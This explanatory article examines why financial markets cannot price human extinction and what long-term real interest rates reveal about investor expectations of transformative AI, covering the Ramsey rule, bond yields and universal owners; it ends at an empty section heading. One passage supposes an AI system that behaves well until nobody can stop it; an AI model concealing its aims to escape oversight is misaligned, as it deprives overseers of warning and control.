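# Why financial markets cannot price human extinction, and what interest rates say about expectations of transformative AI

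## How asset prices and interest rates weigh the future

Transformative artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that would change the economy or human prospects at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasters disagree by decades about when it will arrive, if it arrives at all. Because investors stake money on the future, some economists have looked to financial markets for another forecast, especially to the interest rates on long-term government debt. But people also fear that such AI could cause human extinction, and nobody would be left to collect on a bet that it would. Judging what markets can reveal about AI therefore requires understanding how prices account for the future in ordinary times.

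### What economists mean by transformative AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed the informal definition of transformative AI in 2016. It is broader than "artificial general intelligence", because a technology could transform the world without matching every human ability. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, made it measurable by splitting it into two extreme cases. In the first, AI is "aligned", meaning that it pursues goals that match human values, and it raises the growth of world output above 30% a year. In the second, it is unaligned and causes human extinction.

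The 30% threshold is Tom Davidson's definition of "explosive growth", roughly ten times the normal rate. An economy growing by 30% a year doubles in less than three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. Chow and colleagues offer the figure as a rough approximation. Their two cases also leave out a good deal, such as AI that lifts growth to 6%, or AI that permanently strips people of power without killing them. The second omission matters when comparing market prices with surveys, because people who have lost power may still own bonds. The median respondent in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers gave a 10% chance to a bad outcome from human-level AI, but the question covered both extinction and "severe disempowerment".

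*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) defines transformative AI more loosely, as AI with a large and sustained effect on living standards, particularly through consumption or existential risk (here, the risk of human extinction). The definition has no numerical threshold.

### Price, payoff and the discount factor

An asset is a claim on future payments, and its present value is what those payments are worth today. Finance theory finds that value by multiplying the payoff in each possible future by a discount factor, then averaging over the futures according to their probabilities. The discount factor is what one unit of consumption in a given future state is worth today. In the notation of Andrews and Farboodi,

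V = E[M × Y]

where V is the price, Y the payoff, M the discount factor and E the average over possible futures.

Suppose that next year will be either good or bad, with equal chances. In a good year people have plenty, so an extra dollar then is worth only 90 cents today. In a bad year they are short of money, and an extra dollar is worth a full dollar today. Three assets that each pay $100 on average then sell at three different prices:

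| Asset | Pays in a good year | Pays in a bad year | Price today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company share | $120 | $80 | $94 |
| Safe bond | $100 | $100 | $95 |
| Insurance-like asset | $80 | $120 | $96 |

The share's price is (0.5 × 0.90 × $120) + (0.5 × 1.00 × $80) = $54 + $40 = $94. It is the cheapest because its larger payoff comes when people need money least.

Prices therefore reflect both how likely a state is and how much people would value money in it. In this example, a claim that pays $1 only in the bad year costs 50 cents, and a claim that pays $1 only in the good year costs 45 cents. Anyone who read those prices as betting odds would put the chance of a bad year at about 53%, although the true chance is 50%.

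That error is small because the two discount factors are close together. The error can be arbitrarily large when the discount factor is zero. Textbook theory rules this case out, since a claim that might one day pay would then be free. Andrews and Farboodi allow two exceptions: extinction, after which nobody is left to value a payment, and a "post-scarcity" economy, where everyone could consume without limit and an extra dollar would make nobody better off. A claim that pays only in such a state costs nothing today, whether the chance of reaching it is 1% or 50%.

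### Bonds, yields and real interest rates

A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell. The simplest kind, a zero-coupon bond, makes one payment at the end of its term. Its yield is the yearly return that it gives at its current price. For a bond that pays $1 after h years and sells today at price P,

yield = P^(−1/h) − 1

A bond that pays $100 in ten years and sells for $74.41 yields 3% a year. If its price drops to $67.56, the yield rises to 4%. Price and yield move in opposite directions because the final payment is fixed, so a buyer who pays less for it earns more. A given change in yield affects the price of a longer-term bond more. The rise from 3% to 4% lowers the price of the ten-year bond by about 9%, but it would lower the price of a similar thirty-year bond by about 25%. Traders measure changes in yield in basis points, each a hundredth of a percentage point, so this rise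 is 100 basis points.

Most government bonds also pay interest before they mature. The US Treasury's *Understanding Pricing and Interest Rates* gives the example of a 20-year bond that pays 1.750% a year on its face value and sold at auction for $98.34 per $100. The buyer receives the interest plus a gain of $1.66 at maturity, which together bring the yield to 1.850%.

These are nominal yields, which are not adjusted for inflation. The real interest rate is the yearly return on lending after inflation, roughly the nominal yield minus expected inflation. If a bond yields 5% and lenders expect prices to rise by 2% a year, the real rate is about 3%. It is hard to know what inflation lenders expect. Chow and colleagues point out that in September 2023 US consumer prices had risen by 3.7% over the previous year, while professional forecasters expected inflation of 2.7%. A researcher who subtracted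 past inflation instead of the forecast would have underestimated the real rate by one percentage point.

Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities, or TIPS, largely avoid the problem. The US government has issued them since 1997 and now sells them for terms of 5, 10 and 30 years. The principal, which the government pays interest on and repays at the end of the term, rises and falls with consumer prices. To adjust it, the US Treasury multiplies the original principal by an index ratio, the current consumer price index divided by its level when the bond was issued. In the Treasury's worked example, an investor holds $1,000 of a five-year TIPS with an interest rate of 0.125%. When the ratio is 1.01165, the principal becomes $1,011.65 and half a year's interest on it is 63 cents. Because the payments keep pace with prices, the yield on TIPS is already a real yield, and nobody has to estimate expected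 inflation to read it.

The measure has flaws. TIPS are harder to trade quickly than ordinary Treasury bonds, so investors want some extra yield. Long TIPS also carry a term premium, the extra yield investors ask for holding a long bond instead of a series of short ones. As the US Treasury's *Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS)* explains, an investor who holds one to maturity never gets back less than the original principal, even if prices have fallen, and that guarantee also has value. Chow and colleagues judge these distortions modest, and probably smaller than the errors in estimating expected inflation. The distortions could still account for part of a small change in yields.

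### The basic interest-rate rule

The real rate depends on how people weigh consumption now against consumption later. Consider a household that could lend one more unit of consumption for a year at the real rate r. Let C₀ be what it consumes this year and C₁ what it will consume next year, and let u′(C) stand for the value it puts on one extra unit when it already consumes C. Lending costs the household u′(C₀) today. Next year it gets back 1 + r units, each worth u′(C₁), provided that anyone is alive to enjoy them. The household also cares somewhat less about next year simply because it is later. It will be content with what it is lending when cost and benefit match:

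u′(C₀) = (1 + r) × (1 − δ) × u′(C₁) / (1 + ρ)

Here ρ is impatience, the yearly rate at which people discount the future simply because it is later. The extinction hazard δ is the yearly probability of human extinction, given survival so far. It differs from a person's own risk of dying because someone who expects to die may still save for their children, who would also die in an extinction.

What remains is how fast u′ falls as people get richer. The usual assumption is that u′(C) = C^(−θ), where θ is the risk aversion coefficient. With θ = 1, a household that becomes 10% richer values an extra unit about 9% less; with θ = 2, about 17% less. If consumption grows at the rate g, the balance above becomes

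1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^θ / (1 − δ)

and when the rates are small this is very nearly

**r = ρ + δ + θg**

Economists call this the Ramsey rule. Chow and colleagues include δ in ρ and write 1/σ in place of θ, where σ measures how willing people are to shift spending from one year to another.

In an ordinary case with impatience of 1%, no extinction hazard, θ = 1 and consumption growth of 2% a year, the rule gives 1% + 0% + 1 × 2% = 3%, and the exact formula gives 3.02%. This is fairly close to the ten-year real yield in the United States, which was 2.36% on 13 July 2026 according to YCharts' *10 Year Real Treasury Rate* (2026), which uses Treasury data.

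The growth term comes from consumption smoothing, the wish to spread spending over time. As Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) explains, people who expect to consume much more in the future will want to borrow now. Every borrower needs a lender, so the real rate rises until enough people are willing to lend. The hazard term also affects the rate through saving, because people who doubt that there will be a next year want a higher return before they save for it.

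The size of growth's effect on the rate is much less certain than its direction. According to Chow and colleagues, economists usually set σ between 0.2 and 2, which means a θ between 0.5 and 5. In the ordinary case, a θ of 0.5 gives a real rate of 2%, and a θ of 5 gives 11%.

It also leaves out uncertainty. People who are unsure of their future income save more, and this precautionary saving lowers the rate. Under standard assumptions, the reduction is ½θ² times the variance of consumption growth. With θ = 2 and growth that typically strays two percentage points from its average, the rate falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If growth typically strays by ten points, the rate falls by two points. With impatience of 1% and average growth of 2%, as in the ordinary case, but θ = 2, that lowers the real rate from 5% to 3%. A technology that might make people very rich or leave them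 poor could push r in both directions at once.

Finally, the rule applies to the long run. When a central bank raises interest rates, prices and wages adjust slowly, so the real rate rises, spending falls, and high rates accompany weak growth for a year or two. Over a decade or more, prices have time to adjust, and Chow and colleagues expect faster growth to bring higher rates, so they study bonds with maturities of ten years or more.

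### Efficient markets and the puzzle of extinction

A bond yield can serve as a forecast only if the bond's price reflects what investors know. The efficient market hypothesis is the claim that prices already reflect the available information, so nobody can reliably profit from it. This is plausible because investors whose information suggests that a bond is overpriced can profit by selling it, and their selling lowers the price until the opportunity is gone. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish relied on this idea in *AGI and the EMH* (2023), a blog post that preceded their paper, when they argued that low long-term real rates meant either that transformative AI was decades away or that markets were badly wrong.

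The efficient market hypothesis allows for prices that turn out to be wrong. A lottery ticket can sell for exactly its average payoff and still, almost always, prove worthless. The hypothesis also allows for poorly informed investors, as long as the well-informed ones have enough money to move the price. Inferring beliefs from prices requires a separate model, such as the Ramsey rule, and if that model is wrong, even a perfectly efficient bond market will lead readers to the wrong conclusion. The hypothesis also assumes that investors who are right will be alive to collect their profits.

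That last assumption fails in the case of extinction. An asset that pays out only if humanity dies is worth nothing to anyone, so its price cannot show how likely investors think extinction is. Yet the fear of extinction may still change how much people will pay today for money in the future. The safe bond in the earlier example costs $95 and pays $100 next year, a yield of about 5.3%. If investors come to believe there is a 2% chance that nobody will survive the year, and nothing else changes, the payment is worth something to them only in the other 98% of cases. They will then pay no more than $93.10, and the yield rises to about 7.4%, even though the bond has no connection with AI and the government's promise to pay is as good as before.

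## The view that markets cannot price extinction or reward caution

If fear of extinction lowers the price of safe bonds, it lowers the price of every other asset too, and an investor who saw the danger early earns nothing if it happens. Some economists and investment strategists conclude that asset prices reveal little about the chance of extinction. A related argument is that share prices give companies little reason to avoid causing extinction.

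### The argument in its holders' words

In *Speculators Foresee No Catastrophe*, a post on his blog, the economist Robin Hanson remarked in passing that "speculative markets wouldn't price in the risk of extinction", because investors and their assets would perish together. He took this to be obvious, and spent most of the post on what one might learn from prices about lesser disasters.

His starting point was a model by the economists Pindyck and Wang, who used US share returns and other economic data to infer what investors believe about sudden losses of capital. In their model a shock arrives about every 1.4 years, and most shocks are small. The chance of at least one shock that destroys more than a fraction L of all capital within T years is

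1 − exp[−λT(1 − L)^α]

where λ is the number of shocks per year (0.734) and α sets how quickly larger losses become rarer (23.17). For a loss of 15% or more, the formula gives 1.7% a year and 57% over fifty years. Hanson then tried larger losses. Over two centuries, the chance of losing more than half of all capital came out at 1.6 in 100,000. He also tried an α of 6.27, which other economists had estimated from past falls in consumption. The chance of losing half rose to 85%, but the chance of losing 95% was still only one in a million. Hanson asked how likely extinction could be if investors saw almost no chance of a disaster that came close to it.

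Hanson's question suggests an indirect way to estimate extinction risk from prices, but it relies on a long extrapolation. He added that the formula is based on ordinary price movements and would miss very large disasters that follow a different pattern. Extinction by AI might be one of these. If an AI system became impossible to stop, the damage might go from slight to total without passing through a 95% loss, and we could not infer anything about extinction from the rarity of 95% losses.

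Peter Berezin, chief global strategist at the investment research firm BCA Research, turned the same idea into advice. In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, his BCA Research report *Rising Risk Of A Nuclear Apocalypse* put the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war within twelve months at "an uncomfortably high 10%", a line quoted in MoneyWeek's *Pricing Armageddon*. He nevertheless advised clients to stay bullish on stocks. Once a missile is on its way, he wrote, "the size and composition of your portfolio becomes irrelevant", so from a financial point of view investors "should largely ignore existential risk". He stressed to eFinancialCareers' *Ex-Goldman Sachs economist* (2022) that he was not predicting that shares would rise in a nuclear war. Shares might become worthless, but so would everything else, so investors who cannot hedge against the war may as well own assets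 that will do well if it doesn't happen.

In a column that Daily Maverick reprinted, the economist Willem Buiter (2022) agreed that nobody can hedge against the apocalypse but denied that the risk is irrelevant to what a share is worth. A share's fair value depends on its future dividends, and a higher chance of annihilation makes those dividends less likely. If prices had not fallen to match, he argued, the stock market was in an "apocalypse-denial bubble". Shareholders could then lose money even without a war, once other investors recognised the danger.

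A simple case shows how far the two men disagree. Suppose a share will be worth $100 in a year if there is no war and nothing if there is. Ignoring interest, an investor who gives war a 10% chance should pay no more than $90. If the share costs $100, Buiter is right that it is overpriced. But the same risk lowers the fair value of a bond that pays in a year by 10%, since, as Buiter noted, even top-rated government debt would default in a nuclear apocalypse. The risk therefore gives investors no reason to prefer one asset to the other.

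Investors applied similar reasoning to AI companies in September 2026. That month, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning. The AI company was expected to sell shares to the public soon. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described the alarm that followed, as millions of people learned that AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. Reporters for Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) asked Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse. He said no, and added that whether a company might end civilisation "isn't necessarily a question that comes up in our meetings". Axios concluded that an investor can do little about the risk if it really is the end of civilisation.

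A handful of interviews is weak evidence of what investors believe. An investor who thinks extinction is impossible and one who gives it a 10% chance could rank companies in the same order, for the reason Berezin gave. The investors interviewed could therefore be indifferent because they don't believe in the risk or because believing in it wouldn't change how they rank companies.

### Why extinction risk cancels out of relative prices

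Andrews and Farboodi give the argument a precise form. They start from the earlier rule V = E[M × Y], in which the discount factor M is zero after extinction. If p is the chance that humanity dies out before the payment date, the rule becomes

V(Y) = (1 − p) × E[M × Y | survival] + p × 0

The vertical bar means "given", so the first average covers only futures with survivors. Now take a second asset that pays Y′ on the same date. Its holders face the same p, and the ratio of the two prices is

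V(Y) / V(Y′) = {(1 − p) × E[M × Y | survival]} / {(1 − p) × E[M × Y′ | survival]}

The factor (1 − p) appears above and below the line and cancels, which leaves

**V(Y) / V(Y′) = E[M × Y | survival] / E[M × Y′ | survival]**

The chance of extinction does not change the price of the company share relative to the safe bond. In the earlier table of three assets, the share cost $94 and the bond $95. A 2% chance of extinction lowers those prices to $92.12 and $93.10, and a 50% chance lowers them to $47 and $47.50. The share costs 98.9% as much as the bond in every case.

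Andrews and Farboodi use the ratio as a diagnostic, which they later apply to actual bonds. If the ratio changes, investors must have changed their minds about something besides the chance of extinction. An unchanged ratio is much less informative, because the chance of extinction could still have risen or fallen by any amount.

The cancellation also doesn't depend on which company causes the extinction. Suppose an AI company might cause human extinction, a bakery certainly will not, and both will pay their owners on the same date. A rise in the chance of extinction lowers the value of both companies' shares by the same percentage, so an investor who expects the AI company to kill everyone has no financial reason to hold the bakery's shares instead.

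This argument assumes that the disaster leaves no survivors. If some people expected to survive, they might pay more now for assets that would keep their value afterwards, which would change relative prices.

The cancellation also depends on a common payment date. A later payment leaves more time for extinction to happen first, so the risk lowers the value of late payoffs relative to early ones. With an extinction hazard of 2% a year, a payment due in one year loses 2% of its value, a payment due in ten years loses 18%, and a payment due in thirty years loses 45%. For a bond with a single payment in h years, the model in Andrews and Farboodi's appendix implies

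1 + yield = (1 + yield without extinction risk) × (1 − p)^(−1/h)

A steady 2% annual risk of extinction raises yields at every maturity by about two percentage points. If investors instead expected five safe years and then a 10% chance of extinction over the next five, the five-year yield would not change, but the ten-year yield would rise from, say, 3% to about 4.1%.

The same rise in yields could instead reflect the prospect of a post-scarcity economy, which in Andrews and Farboodi's model has the same effect on bond prices as the prospect of extinction.

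The timing effect can also be mistaken for a penalty on dangerous companies. A 2% annual risk of extinction would cut the value of an AI company whose profits are twenty years away by a third, while a tobacco company that pays out most of its profits soon would lose much less. But a harmless forestry company with profits as distant as the AI company's would also lose a third.

### A fast plan and a cautious plan

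Suppose an AI company must choose between two plans. The fast plan will pay its owners 100 if humanity survives, but carries a 10% risk of extinction. The cautious plan will pay them 90, with a 2% risk. All the other assets in the world will pay 10,000 if humanity survives. For simplicity, assume that every payment falls on the same date, there is no interest, and money is worth the same in every future with survivors.

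| | Fast plan | Cautious plan |
|---|---|---|
| Company's payoff if humanity survives | 100 | 90 |
| Risk of extinction | 10% | 2% |
| Value of the company today | 90 | 88.2 |
| Value of all other assets today | 9,000 | 9,800 |
| Value of everything today | 9,090 | 9,888.2 |

The company is worth 1.8 more under the fast plan, so its owners choose that plan, and the owners of everything else lose 800. The company's owners in this example know the risk and take all of it into account, but only as it affects their own payoff, which is about 1% of the total.

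The company's owners do value safety. If the company could cut the fast plan's risk from 10% to 2% for free, its value would rise from 90 to 98, and the owners would accept any payoff above about 91.8 in return for that reduction. The claim that markets cannot reward caution is therefore too strong, but the reward is far too small. With the cautious plan's risk fixed at 2%, the owners would give up speed only if the fast plan's risk exceeded 11.8%, while somebody who owned every asset in the table would do so at about 2.1%.

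Economists call such a loss an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts AI risk with a roof that will fail in ten years. Even a homeowner who plans to sell this year has a reason to repair the roof, because a buyer will pay more for a house with a sound one. Resale value usually makes owners care about what happens after they sell. A company that pays to reduce the risk of extinction slightly raises the value of every house in the world, but it collects only the increase in the value of its own shares.

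In the Australian Treasury's lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), Andrew Leigh, an economist and a minister in the Australian government, called this "the missing market for survival". He observed that markets have more ways to reward whoever builds a more capable model than whoever delays a dangerous one. Future generations have the most to lose, he said, but they cannot buy insurance or pay anyone alive today to be careful. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), investors are also pressing the leading AI companies to build fast, and public share offerings could add to that pressure.

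The sums in the table leave out the value of people's lives, which no one trades as an asset. Leigh cited work by the economist Charles Jones that tries to include that value. In Jones's baseline calculation, people who care nothing for future generations would still want to spend more than 8% of GDP a year on reducing the existential risk from AI.

The table assumes that everyone knows the risks. Suppose that only one investor knows the fast plan carries a 10% risk of extinction, while everyone else thinks it carries no risk and values the company at 100. She could borrow shares and sell them at 100, hoping to buy them back for less before she has to return them. If humanity survives to the payment date, the shares are worth 100 and she makes nothing. If humanity goes extinct, she dies too and cannot collect any profit. Unless other investors come to share her fear before then, she cannot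 profit, so she has no reason to keep selling until the price falls to 90.

Investors who see no risk in either plan value the company at 100 under the fast plan and 90 under the cautious one, so the advantage of speed grows from 1.8 to 10.

Markets therefore pay nothing to people who foresee extinction, and they let a company ignore most of the loss it might cause. Correcting one of these failures would not correct the other. The company in the table chooses speed even though everyone knows the risks. An owner of all the world's assets would want to avoid extinction, but could not learn from relative share prices which plan was more likely to cause it.

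Leigh also attributed the difficulty of pricing extinction to a lack of data. Insurers know that fire strikes about one house in 300 each year, so they know what to charge, but extinction has no such record. Investors often price risks without one, though. As the blog post *How do we make uncertainty usable* points out, they can't work out a company's chance of bankruptcy in a given month from how often it has gone bankrupt before, yet they include that possibility in its share price. An investor who correctly predicts a bankruptcy can sell in time or bet against the shares, and will be alive to spend the money. Correctly predicting extinction brings no such reward, however much data investors have.

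### Investors who own the whole market

The company in the example chose the fast plan because its owners owned nothing else, but most large investors own a little of everything. A pension fund with 1% of every asset in the table would gain 0.018 if the company chose the fast plan and lose 8 on the rest of its holdings, so it would vote for caution if it believed the figures.

Writers on responsible investment call such funds "universal owners". In *Financing Our Final Hour*, Kemp, Belfield and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to global catastrophes, including those advanced AI might cause. They argued that a fund with a stake in the whole economy defeats its own purpose if it lets one company endanger the others, and that it should use its influence to change that company's behavior.

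Alex Friedman, a former chief financial officer of the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, made a similar proposal in his column *How Many AI Regulators Has the Pope?* (Nepal News, 2026). He accepted that a single technology company can rationally take more risk to beat its rivals. But he argued that a calamity anywhere would cause losses throughout the portfolios of sovereign wealth funds, public pension funds and large endowments. He wants a group of these funds to provide capital only to companies that meet agreed standards of AI oversight, including independent safety audits. The funds would also report their exposure to a neutral body, which would publish benchmarks.

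Friedman estimated that these institutions manage more than $75 trillion, about 70% of world GDP, and described them as owners of a majority of the world economy. The comparison exaggerates their power because it measures wealth built up over many years against one year of output, and the world's total wealth is several times its GDP.

These funds also have few good ways to use their power. Selling shares in a dangerous company does little, because another investor buys them and no money leaves the company. Kemp and colleagues found that campaigns to sell tobacco and arms shares had done almost no financial damage to those industries. Selling doesn't protect the fund either, since a global catastrophe would harm it whatever shares it held.

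Voting against the fast plan, or refusing to finance it, might work better, but only if enough funds do it together. A fund that refuses alone gives up its return, and another investor supplies the money. Every fund would benefit from a lower risk of extinction, including those that did nothing to reduce it, so each has a reason to leave reducing it to others.

Friedman acknowledged that investors' climate alliances had failed, which he blamed on their pledges appearing to cost members money. He argued that his plan would instead manage a financial risk to everything members own. That is true of the pension fund with 1% of everything, but an investor who held only AI shares would still lose by choosing caution. Friedman also said the plan posed no antitrust risk because members would share information through a neutral body without coordinating their portfolio decisions. But a joint rule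 about which companies can receive members' capital looks much like a coordinated decision, and without that rule companies would have less reason to comply.

The behavior of large funds so far suggests that broad ownership is not enough. According to Kemp and colleagues, none of the British funds with "green" or "ethical" principles, which held around £81 billion in 2016, had made reducing global risk an explicit goal. Norway's sovereign wealth fund aims to protect wealth for future generations, but gets most of its new money from oil and gas. It has excluded 16 companies for helping to make nuclear weapons, though on humanitarian grounds rather than to protect the rest of its portfolio.

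### Accidents that leave survivors

Investors do price accidents they expect to survive. Mark Malek, the chief investment officer at Siebert, told Axios that he worries far less about AI ending humanity than about operational or security failures that cost money. His example was CrowdStrike, a security company that lost a good part of its market value after releasing a faulty software update. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on estimating the risks of frontier AI, lists insurers among those who will need to price catastrophic losses.

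Damage to a company's reputation can cost far more than the money at stake in the original decision. Dow Chemical had a $5 million contract to make napalm for the Vietnam War, and Kemp and colleagues cite an estimate that it probably cost the company billions in lost customers, recruiting problems and a damaged name. Google's parent company, Alphabet, withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage, after its employees protested. Lawsuits also affect shareholders, because a company that pays damages has less left for dividends.

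Costs like these could change which plan the owners choose. Suppose that, if humanity survives, the fast plan also carries a 5% chance of a lesser accident that costs the company 40 in damages and lost customers. The expected payoff falls from 100 to 98, and the company's value under the fast plan falls to 0.9 × 98 = 88.2, the same as under the cautious plan. If the accident cost any more, the owners would choose the cautious plan, and the risk of extinction would fall by eight percentage points as a side effect.

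But the threat of such losses is limited because shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth. An accident that did 5,000 of harm would cost the owners in the example no more than 100. The side effect also depends on the same precautions working against both dangers. Careful testing of software updates would prevent another CrowdStrike outage, but it might do nothing about an AI system that behaved well until nobody could stop it. Such a system might cause no small accidents beforehand, so its makers would not see a fall in their share price as a warning.

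Some survivable dangers might even make AI companies more valuable. Axios noted that if AI is dangerous enough, governments and businesses will have to buy more of it to defend themselves, which benefits the companies that sell it. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) models investors who fear a sudden leap in AI that would leave them alive but poorer. They pay extra for shares in the companies most likely to cause that loss, because those shares would pay off if it happened. According to the paper's abstract, Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI generate it. But the same mechanism made the insurance-like asset in the earlier table cost more than the safe bond, because that asset paid most when people were short of money.

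## The view that interest rates reveal what markets expect of AI

Although the risk of extinction cancels out of relative prices, it still raises bond yields. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that the prospect of an AI boom should raise yields as well, so investors who expected AI to cause either extinction or a boom would push up long-term real interest rates. Those rates were low when they first wrote. The thirty-year real rate in the United States ended 2022 at 1.6%, and had been below zero as recently as March. In autumn 2021, Britain sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%. They concluded that financial markets were not pricing in a high probability of transformative AI, good or bad, within the next thirty years.

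### From the blog post to the paper

Chow and colleagues posted *AGI and the EMH* on 10 January 2023. They worked out what real interest rates would be if investors believed published AI forecasts, and told readers who believed those forecasts to bet on rates rising. They called their argument the best existing "outside view" evidence on when AI will arrive, meaning evidence that requires no opinion about the technology itself. But they described it as one of several models a forecaster should consider.

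In the November 2023 paper, Chow and colleagues checked the argument against a wider range of economic models and added regressions of real rates on expected growth. The paper contains no investment advice, and its conclusion is milder. They recommended real rates as a promising tool for forecasting, whereas in the post they had written that markets were "decisively rejecting" the shortest timelines.

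By January 2025, when Marginal Revolution discussed the paper, its title ended in "real interest rates" instead of "asset pricing". The June 2026 version keeps the new title and the original claim. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, summarise the claim as saying that rapid growth and a rogue AI would each raise long-term real rates through consumption smoothing. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the new version also discusses how uncertainty can lower rates through precautionary saving, and has an appendix on models in which AI-driven growth would leave rates flat or reduce them. The 2023 paper already discussed most of these exceptions in its main text, so the revisions seem to have changed the emphasis more than the argument.

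### Why boom and doom both discourage saving

Chow and colleagues give the example of a person who sees a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year, and otherwise expects the same income as this year. If she borrows $10 today at an interest rate of zero, she will have to repay it only if humanity survives, so her expected repayment is $5. She will want to borrow at any rate below 100%. At 100%, she would have a 50% chance of repaying $20, so her expected repayment would equal the $10 she borrowed.

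Suppose instead that she is certain to survive and to consume twice as much next year. With a risk aversion coefficient of 1, an extra dollar next year will be worth half as much to her as an extra dollar today, so she will again want to borrow at any rate below 100%. Leaving impatience aside, a 50% chance of extinction and a guaranteed doubling of consumption have the same effect on the rate she would accept.

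The real interest rate rises when most people want to borrow, and in a boom companies borrow more too. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin said that AI firms' borrowing to build data centres was probably raising rates already, and pointed to a bond issue of about $27 billion by Meta. In a February 2026 speech that Christensen and Rudebusch quote, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said that businesses would invest more to take advantage of AI and that households expecting higher wages might save less. He had modestly raised his estimate of the long-run real rate the year before because of higher productivity. Companies that expected extinction would have no such reason to borrow, so the case for higher rates would then depend only on people saving less.

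The example of a single borrower treats the economy as if it were one household. Real people lose their jobs or fall ill, and they cannot fully insure themselves against it, so they save a buffer. Economists say that markets are incomplete when this insurance is missing. Chow and colleagues take a benchmark case from the economist Iván Werning, in which these personal risks do not depend on how the whole economy is doing. In the notation of the basic rule, it gives

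r = ρ + δ + θg − γ

where γ reflects the income risk facing whoever most wants to save. The buffer lowers the rate, but an extra point of growth still raises it by θ points. If γ is one point, the ordinary case gives a real rate of 2% instead of 3%, and 30% growth gives 30% instead of 31%. Incomplete markets could therefore help explain why rates are usually lower than the simple rule predicts without hiding an expected boom. This holds only if γ stays the same, however, and an AI boom that put many people's jobs at risk would raise it.

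Another objection is that people do not live forever and may not plan for a distant future. Economists study this with overlapping generations models, in which each person lives for, say, two periods and new people keep arriving. In the version that Chow and colleagues use, growth still raises the real rate one for one. They attribute this to lower saving, but that does not seem quite right for the textbook model, where people earn wages only in youth. With θ = 1, the young save a fixed share of their wages whatever growth they expect. The rate rises because their savings buy too little capital for the more productive economy that follows, so capital earns a higher return. Fear of extinction does raise the rate by reducing saving, since the young put less aside for an old age they may not reach.

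The gains from AI might also go to a small elite, and everyone else would then have good reason to keep saving. Chow and colleagues reply in the post that rich investors influence prices more than poor ones do, and that 30% growth across an economy would have to benefit most people. The second reply is open to doubt, because total output could rise sharply while wages fell.

### What certain growth and likely extinction would do to rates

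If everyone in the ordinary case knew that growth would be 30% a year instead of 2%, the real rate would rise from 3% to 1% + 0% + 1 × 30% = 31%. (The exact formula gives 31.3%.) With a θ of 0.5, at the low end of the usual range, it would still rise to 16%. Real rates had never gone above 5% in the data that Chow and colleagues collected from inflation-linked bonds.

Long-term interest rates would rise even if investors expected the boom to be decades away. If they knew that growth would stay at 2% for twenty years and then jump to 30%, the yield on a thirty-year bond would already be 11.7%. The yield on a ten-year bond would still be about 3%, so the longest bonds matter most for this argument.

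For extinction, suppose there is a 50% chance that humanity dies out within thirty years, spread evenly so that the hazard is the same every year. The yearly hazard δ then solves

(1 − δ)^30 = 0.5

which gives δ = 2.3%. The real rate rises by about 2.3 points, from 3% to 5.3%. An even chance that everyone will be dead within three decades thus adds far less than the 28 points from explosive growth. But the growth calculation assumed certainty, and a boom that is merely possible has a much smaller effect.

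### How weak the signal is at modest probabilities

Suppose the holder of a thirty-year bond thinks that, with probability p, the payment will be worthless to her when it arrives. With continuous compounding, the earlier formula for yields under extinction risk implies a rise of

**−ln(1 − p) / 30**

For a ten-year bond, the divisor is 10. The table shows the rise in percentage points for several values of p, the chance that the payment will be worthless by the time it is due.

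| Chance that the payment is worthless | Rise in ten-year yield | Rise in thirty-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| 10% | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| 20% | 2.23 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 6.93 | 2.31 |
| 90% | 23.03 | 7.68 |

The formula also works, at least approximately, for explosive growth. Suppose there is a 10% chance that growth jumps to 30% tomorrow and a 90% chance that it stays at 2%. A bond's price is an average of what its payment is worth in each possible future. After thirty years of 30% growth, people would consume about 2,600 times as much as today, so the payment would be worth almost nothing to them. A thirty-year bond therefore loses about 10% of its value, just as it would with a 10% chance of extinction, and its yield rises by 0.35 points. Even faster growth would make almost no difference, because the payment's value cannot fall below zero. Putting the average growth rate of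 4.8% into the basic rule would overstate the rise, giving a real rate of 5.8%, or 2.8 points more than in the ordinary case.

A third of a percentage point is hard to detect. During 2022 the US thirty-year real rate rose by two points, from −0.4% to 1.6%. Chow and colleagues themselves thought inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy were much more plausible causes than AI. If a reader had attributed the whole rise to a new fear of extinction, the formula would have given a 45% chance of extinction within thirty years. Nobody knows what the rate would be without AI to within about a third of a point, which is the precision needed to detect a 10% chance in bond yields.

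Low real rates are therefore good evidence that investors do not think transformative AI is both likely and close, but they provide very little evidence about whether investors see a 10% chance of extinction. In the 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the median probability given for a very bad outcome was 10%. Investors could have held the same view, and expected all of that risk to fall within thirty years, without any visible effect on yields.

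The signal is stronger for people who also expect explosive growth, because p covers both possibilities. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance and explosive growth a 50% chance has a p of about 60%, enough to raise the thirty-year yield by three percentage points. The signal is also stronger for people who expect AI soon, as the ten-year column shows. Many of the forecasters whom Chow and colleagues set out to challenge held both beliefs.

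### How Chow, Halperin and Mazlish treat probabilities

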